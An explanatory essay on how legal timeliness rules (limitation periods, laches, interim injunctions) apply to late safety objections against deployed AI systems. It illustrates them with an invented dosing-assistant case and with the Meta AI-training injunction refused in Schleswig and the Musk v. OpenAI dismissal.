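# Whether delay should count against a safety objection to a deployed AI system

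## What counts as a late objection, and four things lateness can affect

Safety objections to AI systems often arrive after the systems are in use, and an early reply is to ask why, if the problem is so serious, nobody raised it before. An objection here is a claim that a system is unsafe or unlawful, made to someone able to act on it, such as a developer, a court or a regulator. An objection that asks for the system to stop, temporarily or permanently, is a halt request. Courts, agencies and employers have rules about late objections, some written and some customary, and the consequences under those rules vary widely.

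In an invented case, a company announces an assistant that answers questions about medicines. In month one an engineer reading test logs notices an answer that confuses milligrams with micrograms. She assumes a bad test file caused it and moves on. The company releases the assistant in month two. In month seven she sees the same mistake again and, after a week's work, can reproduce it at will. In month eight a user takes a wrong dose and ends up in hospital. In month nine, when the assistant has millions of users, the engineer writes to the head of safety, describes the fault, and asks the company to switch the assistant off until someone fixes it.

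### Late, counted from when?

Every timeliness rule needs a trigger, the event that starts the clock. Her story offers five.

| Trigger | Month | Age of her report in month nine |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement of the system | 0 | nine months |
| Her first suspicion | 1 | eight months |
| Release | 2 | seven months |
| Her firm knowledge | 7 | two months |
| The harm | 8 | one month |

Under a three-month limit, the engineer is comfortably in time if the clock starts at firm knowledge or at the harm, but months late if it starts at any of the other three points, even though her conduct is the same in every row. A similar limit applies in the English courts, where people who challenge a public body's decision must file promptly, and at the latest three months after their grounds first arose, as Estates Gazette explains.

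The same choice can decide real disputes. In the US Supreme Court case *Corner Post, Inc. v. Board of Governors* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 had joined a lawsuit in 2021 against a federal rule on debit-card fees. The Federal Reserve Board had published the rule in July 2011, and the usual limit for suing the US government is six years. The appeals court counted from publication, so time had run out in 2017, before the truck stop opened. The Supreme Court counted from when the rule injured the business, so the complaint was in time.

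Justice Barrett's opinion in that case distinguishes two kinds of deadline. A statute of limitations runs from when the claimant can first sue, and is meant to encourage people to pursue known claims promptly. A statute of repose runs from the defendant's last relevant act, and is meant to free the defendant after a set time, even if no one has been harmed yet. A deadline that runs from the system's release would work like a statute of repose, protecting the engineer's company regardless of what she knew or when.

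The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product liability law that treats software as a product, sets two time limits for claims over products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has three years to sue from the day they knew, or should reasonably have known, of the damage, the defect and the identity of a business they can hold liable. A separate ten-year period (25 years for injuries that are slow to appear) runs from the product's arrival on the market and starts again if someone substantially modifies the product. Because AI developers keep updating systems after release, that restart could matter a good deal, but not every update would qualify. Where product-safety rules set no threshold of their own, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first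 risk assessment did not foresee, and must also change the hazard or raise the risk.

The gap between month one and month seven is the awkward part of the engineer's story. English injury law deals with a similar gap by treating claimants as knowing some things they did not know. The statutory test, quoted in an appeal judgment published by The National Archives, includes facts that a person could have observed or found out, including with expert help that it was reasonable to seek. Someone who took all reasonable steps to get that help is not treated as knowing what only an expert could have told them. Another judgment in the same collection places this "constructive knowledge" at the point where claimants had enough notice of their injury to justify further enquiry. By that standard, a strange answer in a test log might have justified spending an hour rerunning the test, in which case her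 delay would count from around month one, even though she honestly blamed the file. It would count from later if she lacked the access needed to reproduce the fault.

Counting the time limit from when the harm occurs is often generous, but not when the harm stays hidden. A judgment on BAILII, a free online library of British case law, cites *Cartledge v E Jopling & Sons* (1963), in which the time limit expired before the victims knew of their injuries.

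Harm may also have no single date. *Petrella v. Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer, Inc.* (US Supreme Court, 2014) concerned a copyright suit over the film *Raging Bull*. The court applied a rule that each new infringing act starts its own three-year period for suing, so an owner who let earlier copies pass can still sue over recent ones. If each wrong dosage answer likewise counts as a new harm, the engineer's report is late for the first one but still prompt for any given tomorrow.

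### What lateness can change

Deciding that she was late does not settle what the company does next, because lateness can affect whether anyone examines her objection, how much they believe it, what they do about it, and what happens to her.

The harshest response to a late objection is a bar, which means rejecting it for lateness without considering whether it is correct. For example, the head of safety might reply that staff had until release to raise faults, and close the file unread. The fault may be real and dangerous, but nobody at the company would learn that from the objection. Courts sometimes impose bars, as when *Musk v. OpenAI* was dismissed because it was filed too late. In *Petrella*, the two lower courts dismissed the whole suit for delay without deciding whether the film infringed copyright, but the US Supreme Court reversed them.

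Under a discount, the head of safety reads the report but trusts it less, or treats it as less pressing, than if it had arrived in month one. One reason to do so is that evidence ages. When English judges decide whether to let a late injury claim proceed under the *Limitation Act 1980* (1980), they consider how far the delay has made the evidence on either side less cogent. If the company deletes its logs after six months, the month-one log is gone and the objector's account of it rests on memory. The other reason is an inference from her silence, which is a guess that she would have spoken sooner if she had thought the fault serious. Neither reason casts much doubt on whether the fault exists if anyone at the company can now reproduce it in five minutes.

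Delay can limit the remedy for an objection without making the objection less believable. The company investigates, agrees with her on every point, and still declines to switch the assistant off, because millions of people now rely on it. Instead, it ships a fix in stages. In month one, the same halt would have meant postponing the launch. American courts reasoned this way in two copyright cases that the Supreme Court describes in *Petrella*. In one, the owners of an architectural design watched a housing development go up and did not act until the builders had finished more than 168 units and buyers had moved into 109 of them. The appeals court let the owners pursue their claim but ruled out demolition. In the other, a copyright owner sought no restraining order until the publisher had printed, packed and shipped the book, and the court left the owner to claim damages.

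A penalty on the speaker affects the engineer but not how the company handles her objection. The company halts the assistant that afternoon, fixes it, and then withholds her bonus because she stayed silent for eight months. Withholding the bonus does not change how safe users are. The US securities regulator imposes this kind of penalty when it reduces the awards of whistleblowers who report late.

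One delay can expose an objector to more than one of these effects, and a judge chooses which applies. Under the *Senior Courts Act 1981*, when someone challenges a public body in England after undue delay, the High Court may refuse permission to bring the case, which is a bar, or hear the case and refuse the order sought, which is a limit on remedy. The court may do either only if it also considers that granting the order would be likely to cause someone substantial hardship or substantially prejudice their rights, or would be detrimental to good administration.

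### Limitation period, laches, interim injunction

Disputes over AI systems have inherited three legal devices for dealing with time, and people often talk as though they were one.

A limitation period sets a fixed time for bringing a legal claim, to provide certainty. In 1957, for example, Congress replaced state periods for copyright claims, which ranged from one year to eight, with a uniform three years. Under English law, a claimant can still sue after the period ends, but the defendant can raise the lateness as a defence, as the judgment on BAILII explains. A defendant who wants a hearing on the substance can choose not to raise it. In English injury cases, a judge can also lift the limit after weighing factors such as the length of the delay, the reasons for it, and how promptly the claimant acted once they knew they might have a claim.

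Laches (an old French word for slackness) is the rule in English and American law that unreasonable delay which harms the other side can defeat a claim for a court order. It sets no fixed time limit. Its purpose is fairness between two particular parties, so length of time alone is not enough. Paula Petrella renewed her father's copyright in 1991, warned the film studio in 1998 and sued in 2009. The trial judge found that the studio had meanwhile invested heavily in the film, that her father had died, and that another key witness appeared to have lost his memory. The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that laches could not block her claim for damages within the three years Congress had allowed, because judges developed the doctrine for claims on which legislators had set no time limit. A judge could still consider her delay when shaping an order or assessing profits. The court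 also distinguished laches from estoppel, which requires that the claimant misled the other side and that the other side suffered a loss as a result. If the engineer had signed a certificate in month two declaring the assistant safe, the company's complaint against her would be closer to estoppel and would not depend on how long she waited.

An interim injunction, which American courts call a preliminary injunction, is a court order that stops conduct before the court has decided the full case. Courts grant it only where the matter is urgent. Its purpose is to hold the parties' positions steady until trial, so a person who has already waited for years will have difficulty explaining why the order cannot wait until then. In the US Supreme Court's *Benisek v. Lamone* (2018), voters asked for an order against Maryland's congressional map six years and three general elections after the state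 had adopted it. The court assumed for argument's sake that they were likely to win their case and still upheld the refusal, partly because they had not shown reasonable diligence and partly because an order would have disrupted an approaching election. Such a refusal does not decide who is right, and the underlying claim can still go to trial. Delay was also the reason a court refused an interim order to stop Meta's AI training.

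### Developers, regulators and insiders

Which of the five dates is fair to use depends partly on who is objecting. A developer controls the system and usually learns of a fault first. The European Union's liability rules are based partly on that control, which a manufacturer has for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. During that time, it cannot escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after release if the cause was faulty software or the lack of an update needed for safety. It can also act on a fault the day it learns of it, which the other parties cannot.

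A regulator has legal powers but learns about problems second-hand, from the developer's notices, complaints, or the press. In the invented case, it may hear nothing until month nine or later. Counting its delay from month one would treat it as having known something that only one engineer knew at the time.

An insider is a current or former employee, contractor or founder with non-public knowledge. She often knows of a problem as early as the developer does, but she can act on it only by speaking up, which risks her livelihood. It is also unclear when her knowledge becomes the company's. If she filed a ticket in month one and no manager opened it, the company could hardly call her late, and an outsider might well date the company's own delay from that ticket.

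### Who has to explain

Delay is unexplained when the objector knew of a problem and gives no credible reason for waiting to raise it. The other side often has to raise the issue of delay, as a defendant does with laches, but the person who waited normally has to explain it, because usually only they can. In *Benisek*, the US Supreme Court put the burden on the voters as the party asking for the order. They blamed a tangled procedural history and state officials who would not cooperate in handing over evidence. The court accepted that the officials' claims of legislative privilege had caused some of the delay, but most of it arose because the voters had not pleaded the relevant claim until 2016.

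The company may be partly responsible for the delay. Judges applying the *Limitation Act 1980* also consider the defendant's conduct, including how it answered reasonable requests for information. If an engineer asked for the production logs in month three and the company didn't provide them until month seven, the engineer has a good explanation for those four months and the company does not.

An explanation for a delay may not excuse it. If the engineer says she was waiting for her shares to vest, her explanation is credible, but many people would think worse of her for the delay. Petrella admitted that she had waited because the film was not making money. The Court of Appeals counted that against her, but the US Supreme Court saw nothing wrong with a copyright owner waiting to see whether a lawsuit was worth the cost.

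## A request to stop Meta's AI training, refused for delay

In June 2025 a Dutch consumer foundation, Stichting Onderzoek Marktinformatie (SOMI), asked a German court to stop Meta from training AI models on the public posts of Facebook and Instagram users. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) thought the training probably broke European data protection law, but it refused the request on 12 August (case 6 UKl 3/25) because SOMI had waited too long without a credible explanation.

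SOMI wanted an interim injunction protecting consumers in Germany, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. German law lets approved consumer associations, including ones from other EU countries, sue on behalf of consumers in general. SOMI's main complaint was about consent. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, allows a company to process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh, and Meta relied on its interest in developing AI. SOMI also objected to Meta's use of sensitive data, its use of posts for AI products outside Facebook and Instagram, and its merging of data from the two platforms.

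### Seventy-four days

Meta had tried to start the training once before. In *AI hot mess*, a critique of the litigation, the legal scholar Paulina Jo Pesch traces the plan back to March 2024, when Meta described it to the Irish data protection authority, its lead privacy regulator in the EU. Users learned of it in June 2024. The privacy organisation noyb said it had filed complaints in eleven EU countries, the Irish authority asked Meta to wait, and Meta postponed the training. The judges in Schleswig counted SOMI's delay only from Meta's second attempt, in April 2025.

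| Date (2025) | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April | Meta announces in a press release that training will start soon | 0 |
| 17 and 19 April | Meta emails users | 3 and 5 |
| 12 May | A German consumer association applies for an injunction in Cologne | 28 |
| 22 May | Hearing in Cologne | 38 |
| 23 May | The Cologne court rejects the application | 39 |
| 27 May | Training starts | 43 |
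| 13 June | SOMI sends Meta a warning letter | 60 |
| 27 June | SOMI applies for an injunction in Schleswig | 74 |
| 12 August | The Schleswig court refuses | 120 |

SOMI applied 74 days after the announcement and 31 days after training began. It moved fast once it had written to Meta. Its letter set a deadline of 20 June, later extended to 23 June, and it went to court four days after Meta's reply. But the sixty days before the letter needed explaining. SOMI's lawyers had also acted for the association that lost in Cologne, and the letter went out on the day they received the written reasons for that defeat. The dates suggest that SOMI was waiting for the outcome of the Cologne case, though the judgment records no such explanation.

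### How the court reached its refusal

German courts also require urgency, but the law presumes that applications from consumer associations are urgent. The other side can rebut this presumption. If it does, the applicant must explain why the matter is urgent and show that the supporting facts are more likely true than not.

Meta rebutted the presumption by pointing to what SOMI already knew. SOMI did not dispute that it had known about the April press release. In April, Meta's notices also reached SOMI through its Facebook account, along with one of its board members and its finance director.

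Neither German nor EU law sets a fixed deadline after which a matter stops being urgent. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court followed most German high courts, which allow about a month from when the applicant learns of the matter. Citing earlier decisions from Munich and Frankfurt, it held that the month normally begins when the applicant knows for certain that an infringement is coming, even if it has not yet happened. On that basis, SOMI's time started on 14 April and ran out around the middle of May, before Meta had trained on any posts under the new plan.

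The outcome depended largely on the date from which the delay was counted. SOMI applied on day 31 after training started, which most people would read as "about a month", and on day 36 counting from the Cologne hearing, where SOMI said it first understood the extent of Meta's plans. Either starting date would have made the case borderline, but the application was clearly late when counted from the announcement.

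In the summary of principle at the head of the judgment, the court stated that an association loses its urgency if it waits for the announced conduct to begin, at least where more than a month separates announcement and launch and it could have applied in between. Meta's gap was 43 days. If Meta had given two weeks' notice, part of the month would have fallen after the launch. So a developer that announces a practice clearly, and well over a month ahead, faces little risk from a later interim application by an association that saw the notice. The rule usefully rewards early notice, but it also means that an association has to go to court before anyone outside the company has seen the practice in operation.

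The court can accept a longer wait if the applicant gives good reasons for it and makes them credible. The judges asked SOMI before the hearing on 5 August, and again at the hearing, which people at the foundation had learned of the plans, when, and why they had not applied in early or mid-May. SOMI gave no answer that the judges could accept. The application in Cologne also weakened SOMI's case, because it showed that an association relying on the same announcements could be in court within 28 days.

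Another association was already in court over the same training, so SOMI might have explained its delay by saying that a second application had seemed a waste of money. The judges might well have rejected this reason, but they could at least have weighed it.

### A probable breach and no order

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to sensitive data, such as information about a person's health, religion or sexual orientation. A company may process such data only under listed exceptions, which include the person's explicit consent but not the company's legitimate interest.

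The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court was mainly concerned about people without an account. If a woman posts a public photograph of her brother in a hospital bed, the picture may enter the training data even though he never agreed to anything and has no settings to change. Meta replied that it removed identifying details and broke the material into fragments, and that its model was extremely unlikely to output personal data about private individuals. The judges thought this defence counted against Meta, because if the model could output such data at all, the data must be in the model and therefore in the training set. They also expected that someone could at least partly reverse the removal of identifying details. They concluded that a breach of Article 9 was very likely for people without an account, and had been since April.

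Although the court had held that the merits did not matter, it discussed them to answer the claim that SOMI could not have known enough to sue. The judges said that the breach was visible in the April announcement and that a specialist consumer association must have seen it. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it has the awkward consequence that an objector has less time to complain about a plainer breach.

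The judges added that even if the training seriously violated consumers' rights, SOMI had contributed to the violation by failing to act in time. That seems harsh, since Meta did the training and SOMI only failed to try to prevent it. The point is more persuasive when applied to the remedy, because an injunction in early May could still have kept all of the data out of the training.

SOMI's delay barred only its urgent request and did not make the judges doubt its objection. SOMI also had to pay the costs of the proceedings, as the losing side in German civil litigation normally does.

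### SOMI's answers

SOMI argued that it, or its lawyer, understood the extent of the training only at the Cologne hearing on 22 May. The court replied that if the Cologne judges could examine all the disputed questions in May, a court could have examined them for SOMI in May as well. It also said that disagreeing with the result in Cologne did not make the matter urgent again.

SOMI's lawyers also told the judges that the foundation still did not know how far Meta's use of personal data went. The judges answered that this might mean the requests had no basis, since a court can hardly ban a practice that nobody has specified, and that SOMI had in any case specified it in its application. An association that files on the strength of a press release may have too little detail, but it loses its claim to urgency if it waits for more. The court's best reply to this difficulty is that the applicant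 in Cologne filed in time and with enough detail.

A more promising argument was that Meta had ended up doing more than it announced. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court accepted that this could change the outcome. It would have judged the matter differently if Meta had promised to leave out sensitive data and then used it, or had promised to use only the profiles of individuals and then used those of institutions as well. On the evidence, though, it found no such change:

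- **Institutional profiles.** SOMI said that nobody could object to the use of posts by bodies such as schools, even where the posts contained personal data. The judges read Meta's email, which referred to accounts with adult owners, as covering these profiles, since adults run them.
- **Products outside Facebook and Instagram.** Meta had written of "our AI models" in April, and the judges thought a consumer association that specialises in online matters would know about Llama, the model family Meta had offered since 2023.
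- **Data from advertising partners.** SOMI pointed to a privacy policy that took effect on 27 May. Meta denied using such data for training and called it unsuitable. The judges believed Meta, and read the policy as a general list of the data that Meta might process.

Pesch disputes the last two findings. She reports that Llama's role became clear only during the Cologne hearing, and she quotes a statement in the privacy policy that Meta uses information from partners to develop and improve AI technology. The court's position on Llama is stronger than hers, because Meta had already told users in its April emails that it supplied its models to outside developers. Her objection about partner data has merit, since the policy does seem to state the purpose that the court could not find there. If Meta did use partner data, that part of the practice was new on 27 May, and SOMI's 31 days would have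 been close to the customary month.

More broadly, she argues that German law distinguishes between two disputes. An application made before training starts asks a court to prevent a first infringement, while one made afterwards asks it to end an ongoing infringement. She therefore finds it odd for a court to reject the second because the applicant could have brought the first. The rule that the US Supreme Court applied to copies of *Raging Bull* gives each new infringing act its own time limit, which would have favoured SOMI here. The Schleswig judges instead treated the announcement and the training as one course of conduct. In their favour, urgent relief was meant to stop data going in, and a month of training had taken place by 27 June. That suggests an order would have achieved less, though it might still have achieved something.

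Finally, SOMI argued that EU law sets no such deadline and that applicants must have enough time to enforce their rights effectively. The court agreed that there was no fixed deadline, but replied that the EU's Court of Justice also requires urgency before a court grants interim relief. The GDPR guarantees an effective remedy, and German law had offered one that SOMI could have used before the training began.

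### In time in Cologne, and unsuccessful

The consumer association for North Rhine-Westphalia, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, had warned Meta on 30 April and applied to the Higher Regional Court of Cologne on 12 May. The court heard the application ten days later and did not reject it for delay. On 23 May, four days before training began, the court ruled against the association on the merits.

After a summary review, the Cologne judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in training its models and needed the data for this. They counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public, that Meta had removed some identifying details, and that users had about six weeks to opt out. They considered six weeks long enough for an ordinary user to decide. The Schleswig court later gave a consumer association less time than that to decide whether to sue.

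The two courts disagree on sensitive data. The Cologne judges also expected the training set to contain sensitive data about third parties, but they held that if a developer is not seeking out such data, Article 9 forbids its use only after the person affected has asked for its removal. They based this on a ruling about search engines by the EU's Court of Justice. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court remarked that people can look themselves up in a search engine but cannot find out whether they are in a training set. This weakens the comparison, because someone who does not know that a company holds her data is unlikely to ask for its removal.

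SOMI's delay may therefore have seriously hurt its chances. If it had applied in Schleswig by mid-May, judges who were inclined to see a breach would have received the case before training started. They might still have refused, because they gave their view of Article 9 only in passing and Cologne would probably have ruled first.

Acting early also had a drawback, since the Cologne court had only eleven days between application and judgment for a case that combined privacy law, competition law and how language models work. Pesch argues that the judges handled the case badly. By her account, they said at the hearing that merging data from the two platforms would clearly violate the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that restrains the largest online platforms. They also suggested that Meta delay training by two or three months or begin with one platform. Meta declined, and the next day the court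 ruled in its favour on every point. She adds that the judgment describes a Meta manager's statements as formal affirmations, which carry criminal penalties if false, although the statements did not meet the formal requirements.

Her account of the hearing comes from two people who were there, one of whom was involved on the association's side. The official minutes cover six hours in three pages and leave out the discussion, so they neither confirm nor contradict her account. She concedes that judges may properly change their minds after a hearing in a complex case.

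### Two regulators

Both courts heard from the Hamburg data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta's German office. According to Pesch, the commissioner told the Cologne court on 22 May that he had serious concerns about the training and would start an urgent procedure to stop it in Germany. He dropped the plan on 27 May, the day Meta started training, citing the Cologne judgment and the need for a consistent European position.

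He had not entirely changed his mind about the law. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) described him as still critical after the Cologne ruling. On 5 August, ten weeks after abandoning his own procedure, he told the judges in Schleswig that a breach was likely. But his objections were narrower than this might suggest. In Cologne he had accepted in principle that Meta could have a legitimate interest in training on personal data, and had voiced doubts about particular items such as credit card numbers.

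If failing to act in time contributes to an infringement, the commissioner contributed too, and he had the powers of a public authority. The one-month practice did not apply to him because it covers only those who ask a court for urgent relief. Unlike SOMI, he gave a reason for holding back. He wanted one European answer on a service that operates across the EU, which is a respectable reason, but holding back left German users depending on the Irish authority.

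The Irish authority had spent more than a year on Meta's plans. In September 2024 it asked the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's privacy regulators, for an opinion on AI models and personal data, which the Board adopted in December. Meta then revised its plans, the Irish authority recommended further safeguards, and Meta made changes in response. The authority did not prohibit the training, but it told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

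The Irish regulator announced its position on 21 May, the night before the Cologne hearing, in a press release that, according to Pesch, was one page long and cited no provision of the GDPR. She finds the timing suspicious and asks whether a regulator would coordinate with Meta to influence a court, but offers no evidence that this one did. The Cologne judges treated the Irish position as support for their own. The regulator could let the training begin and review the evidence in the autumn, while an association seeking an urgent order had to act by mid-May, based on whatever Meta had chosen to announce.

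### The full action

Ordinary proceedings do not require urgency, so SOMI could still bring a full action over the same training after the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court refused its request. SOMI would first have to answer Meta's argument that SOMI does not meet the legal requirements for a body that sues on behalf of consumers, a question the court left open.

Full proceedings could also lead to a ruling from the EU's Court of Justice, which neither association could get in the summer of 2025. The Cologne judges said their reading of Article 9 was provisional. In a full action they would have to consider referring the question to the Court of Justice, which they could not do in interim proceedings. That court's answer would bind judges in every member state.

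A judgment on the merits would also take much longer to arrive, and training would continue in the meantime. The Cologne judges acknowledged that a developer can delete data from a trained model only to a limited extent. Meta told them it would leave such data out of later training rounds, so that the information would gradually fade. Winning later could stop Meta from adding more posts, but could not easily remove what its models had already learned. Pesch warns that the judgment might come too late for the people whose posts Meta used.

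## Musk v. OpenAI, dismissed as filed too late

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI concerned the company's charitable mission and corporate form, and did not allege a technical fault in any model. The case still bears on late safety objections because a co-founder asked a court to reverse an AI company's course, and after three weeks of testimony the court decided only that he had filed too late. Unlike SOMI, which could still bring a full action against Meta after losing its urgent request, Musk lost the claims themselves, unless an appeal revives them.

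Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015, after agreeing that safety should be a "first-class requirement". Musk gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, to which it moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property. This history comes from FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the January 2026 ruling in which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial.

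Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman reached the jury. The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had given money on the understanding that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and share its technology openly, and that its leaders had abandoned both commitments. The second was unjust enrichment, the claim that they had kept a benefit at his expense that they should in fairness give back. He also accused Microsoft, which invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, of helping with the breach.

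Musk sought to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit company, and have OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives the sum as up to $134 billion.

### Counting back from August 2024

Finet, in *Jury Finds Elon Musk Waited Too Long to Sue OpenAI*, gives the limitation periods as three years for the charitable trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024, according to Law360's docket page, *Musk v. Altman et al* (2024). The cut-off dates were therefore August 2021 for the charitable trust claim and August 2022 for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the same two dates and adds November 2021 for a third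 count, presumably the one against Microsoft.

The Next Web dates the lawsuit to February 2024. Six more months would hardly have helped Musk, since the most awkward evidence against him dated from 2020 or earlier.

Under California's discovery rule, the filing period starts when the claimant discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. OpenAI (2025), in a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, argued that a claimant need only have learned facts that should raise suspicion and prompt an investigation. This standard is close to "constructive knowledge" in English injury law. The jury therefore had to find only that Musk had seen enough by August 2021 that he should have investigated, even if he did not yet know of a broken promise.

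### What reached Musk, and when

The January order on FindLaw contains most of the relevant documents.

| Date | Event | What Musk saw at the time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | Musk tells the other founders to stay a nonprofit or do something on their own; Altman and Brockman reassure him | The reassurances |
| November 2017 | Brockman writes privately that professing commitment to the nonprofit would be a lie if they restructured three months later | Nothing |
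| August 2018 | Altman sends draft terms for a for-profit subsidiary | The draft, which he did not answer |
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces the subsidiary | The announcement, but apparently not the size of its profit cap or the transfer of assets |
| July 2019 | Microsoft announces a $1 billion investment | The public news |
| September 2020 | The press reports Microsoft's exclusive licence to the GPT-3 language model | The reports, which he criticised in public |
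| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion more | The public news |

OpenAI offered two dates by which Musk should have sued or at least investigated. One was 2017, when, by his own testimony, he began to suspect that the others were tricking him. The other was 2019, when he asked Altman to publicly deny having a financial interest in the for-profit arm. Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, so he knew that the founders were discussing commercial structures.

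The 2017 date looks weak because OpenAI had not yet changed anything, and a founder who suspects a plan has no breach to sue over until somebody carries it out. Musk's posts of September 2020 are much stronger evidence that he filed too late. He wrote that the GPT-3 licence seemed "the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. That was roughly the complaint he later brought to court, and he made it eleven months before the earlier cut-off.

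Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that its leaders had misled him about how much. He testified that he had no reason to sue in 2019 because capped returns for investors seemed compatible with a nonprofit. Asked why he did not sue in 2020, he said Altman had reassured him. He said only the $10 billion investment convinced him, because nobody would invest that much without expecting a large return. Finet reports that Musk dated this realisation to 2022, when Microsoft was preparing the deal, but the January order dates his discovery to 2023. The difference could matter for the claim with a two-year time limit, which would have been filed too late if he discovered the truth in the first half of 2022.

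Musk had real evidence of deception. Besides Brockman's notes, he had the March 2019 draft announcement, in which Altman told him investors understood that they should never expect a profit. OpenAI had in fact capped their profits at more than $250 billion. A reader who trusted the draft and didn't know that figure would have had less reason to be suspicious.

Deception delays the start of the limitation period only until the claimant has reason to see through it, and by September 2020 Musk was saying publicly that he had. In January the judge, who had to read the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk, found a genuine dispute about the dates, but Musk lost that dispute at trial.

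Calling Musk's objection late is a little misleading, because only the lawsuit came late. He complained to the people running OpenAI in September 2017, almost seven years before he sued, and in public in 2020. Those complaints then became evidence that he had known. An objector who complains openly for years without suing may therefore fare worse in court than one who keeps quiet, which is a poor incentive. Silence might not have helped Musk, though, because the subsidiary was public knowledge from 2019.

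OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk acted only once he had a rival business to promote. He launched his own AI company, xAI, about a year and a half before suing, and OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, William Savitt, called the case an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk denied this and asked that any money go to OpenAI's nonprofit. His motive was formally irrelevant to whether he had sued in time, but it may have made the jurors less willing to accept his account of when he understood what had happened.

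### A verdict on the date

Judge Gonzalez Rogers used an advisory jury, whose verdict she could reject, but she had indicated that she would very likely follow it. The verdict form had eight questions. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted before deliberations that the first ones, on the statute of limitations, could make the rest unnecessary.

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. and reached a unanimous verdict by 10:23. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that they did not get past the first question. Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it, and dismissed Musk's claims as filed too late, along with the claim against Microsoft.

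A time limit usually spares the parties a trial. Musk and OpenAI went through one before the case was dismissed, because the question of when Musk knew depended on much the same witnesses and emails as the question of what OpenAI had promised.

Both sides then overstated the result. Savitt said the jury had found Musk's account of OpenAI's origins not credible, according to Gulf News (2026). The jurors had answered a question about dates, and could have believed everything Musk said about 2015 while still finding that he knew enough by 2021. Musk complained on X that nobody had ruled on the merits, which is true. He also complained that the decision let people loot charities if they kept it quiet for a few years, but under the discovery rule, the time limit on his claims would not have started to run if OpenAI had kept the change quiet.

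Musk's better argument is that OpenAI changed gradually. If he had sued in the spring of 2019, OpenAI could have answered that it had capped investors' returns and that the nonprofit was still in charge. He asked the court to unwind OpenAI's conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI completed that conversion only in October 2025, fourteen months after he filed the lawsuit that the jury found too late. The rule from the *Raging Bull* case would have suited him better than a single date of discovery.

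### What a fixed deadline protects

Filing deadlines exist partly because evidence fades. Whether Musk attached conditions to his gifts depended on what a few people meant in emails and meetings about a decade before the trial. The emails and Brockman's notes survived, so fading evidence was less of a concern than in many old disputes. It was more of a concern for Altman's alleged reassurance in 2020, where the jurors had to weigh the recollections of two men who had become open enemies.

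Reliance is the stronger reason in this case. If Musk had sued in the spring of 2019, he would have been asking a judge to undo a new subsidiary before Microsoft had invested in it. By the trial, OpenAI was worth $852 billion and moving towards a public listing, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Investors had put money in and employees had built careers there, and most of them had promised Musk nothing. If donors could challenge a company's structure at any time, people would be reluctant to invest in it or work for it.

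Not everyone who relied on the new structure did so innocently. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. The judge thought this and other evidence strong enough for a jury to consider whether Microsoft knew of the alleged breach. Brockman, whose stake was worth about $30 billion, could hardly have been unaware of the nonprofit's history.

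Reliance also justifies limiting the remedy more easily than barring the claim. If Musk had proved his case, a judge could have ordered OpenAI's leaders to pay the nonprofit without breaking up the company. That would have protected most employees and outside investors. A limitation period rules out this kind of compromise in exchange for a deadline that everyone can calculate in advance.

### What the verdict left open

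Until 1964, only the state attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's supreme court then allowed people with a special interest to sue as well, partly because it was impractical to leave all enforcement to one official. OpenAI argued that Musk, as a donor, had no such right. The trial judge, Gonzalez Rogers, rejected that argument in January and held that a donor may sue alongside the attorney general. No appeal court has yet reviewed her ruling in this case, but it does answer the question, which The Next Web describes as unanswered.

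The jury's finding concerned what Musk knew, so it does not restrict the attorneys general of California and Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had declined to join the lawsuit, but The Next Web reports that he obtained safety conditions from OpenAI when he approved the 2025 conversion. Although he is unlikely to challenge a conversion he approved, enforcing those conditions could do more for safety than the payment Musk wanted.

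The University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* concludes that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the duties of nonprofits. Few donors will have as much money or inside knowledge as Musk. His closeness to OpenAI helped give him the right to sue, but it also made it hard for him to claim ignorance.

The public argument continued after the verdict, and the trial gave critics new material. Two former board members, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified about the decision to fire Altman in 2023. Sutskever said he had spent months gathering evidence of what he called a pattern of deception by Altman. Much of this might have stayed private if the judge had ended the case in January, as OpenAI had asked. Legislators and investors can use the testimony whether or not Musk sued in time.

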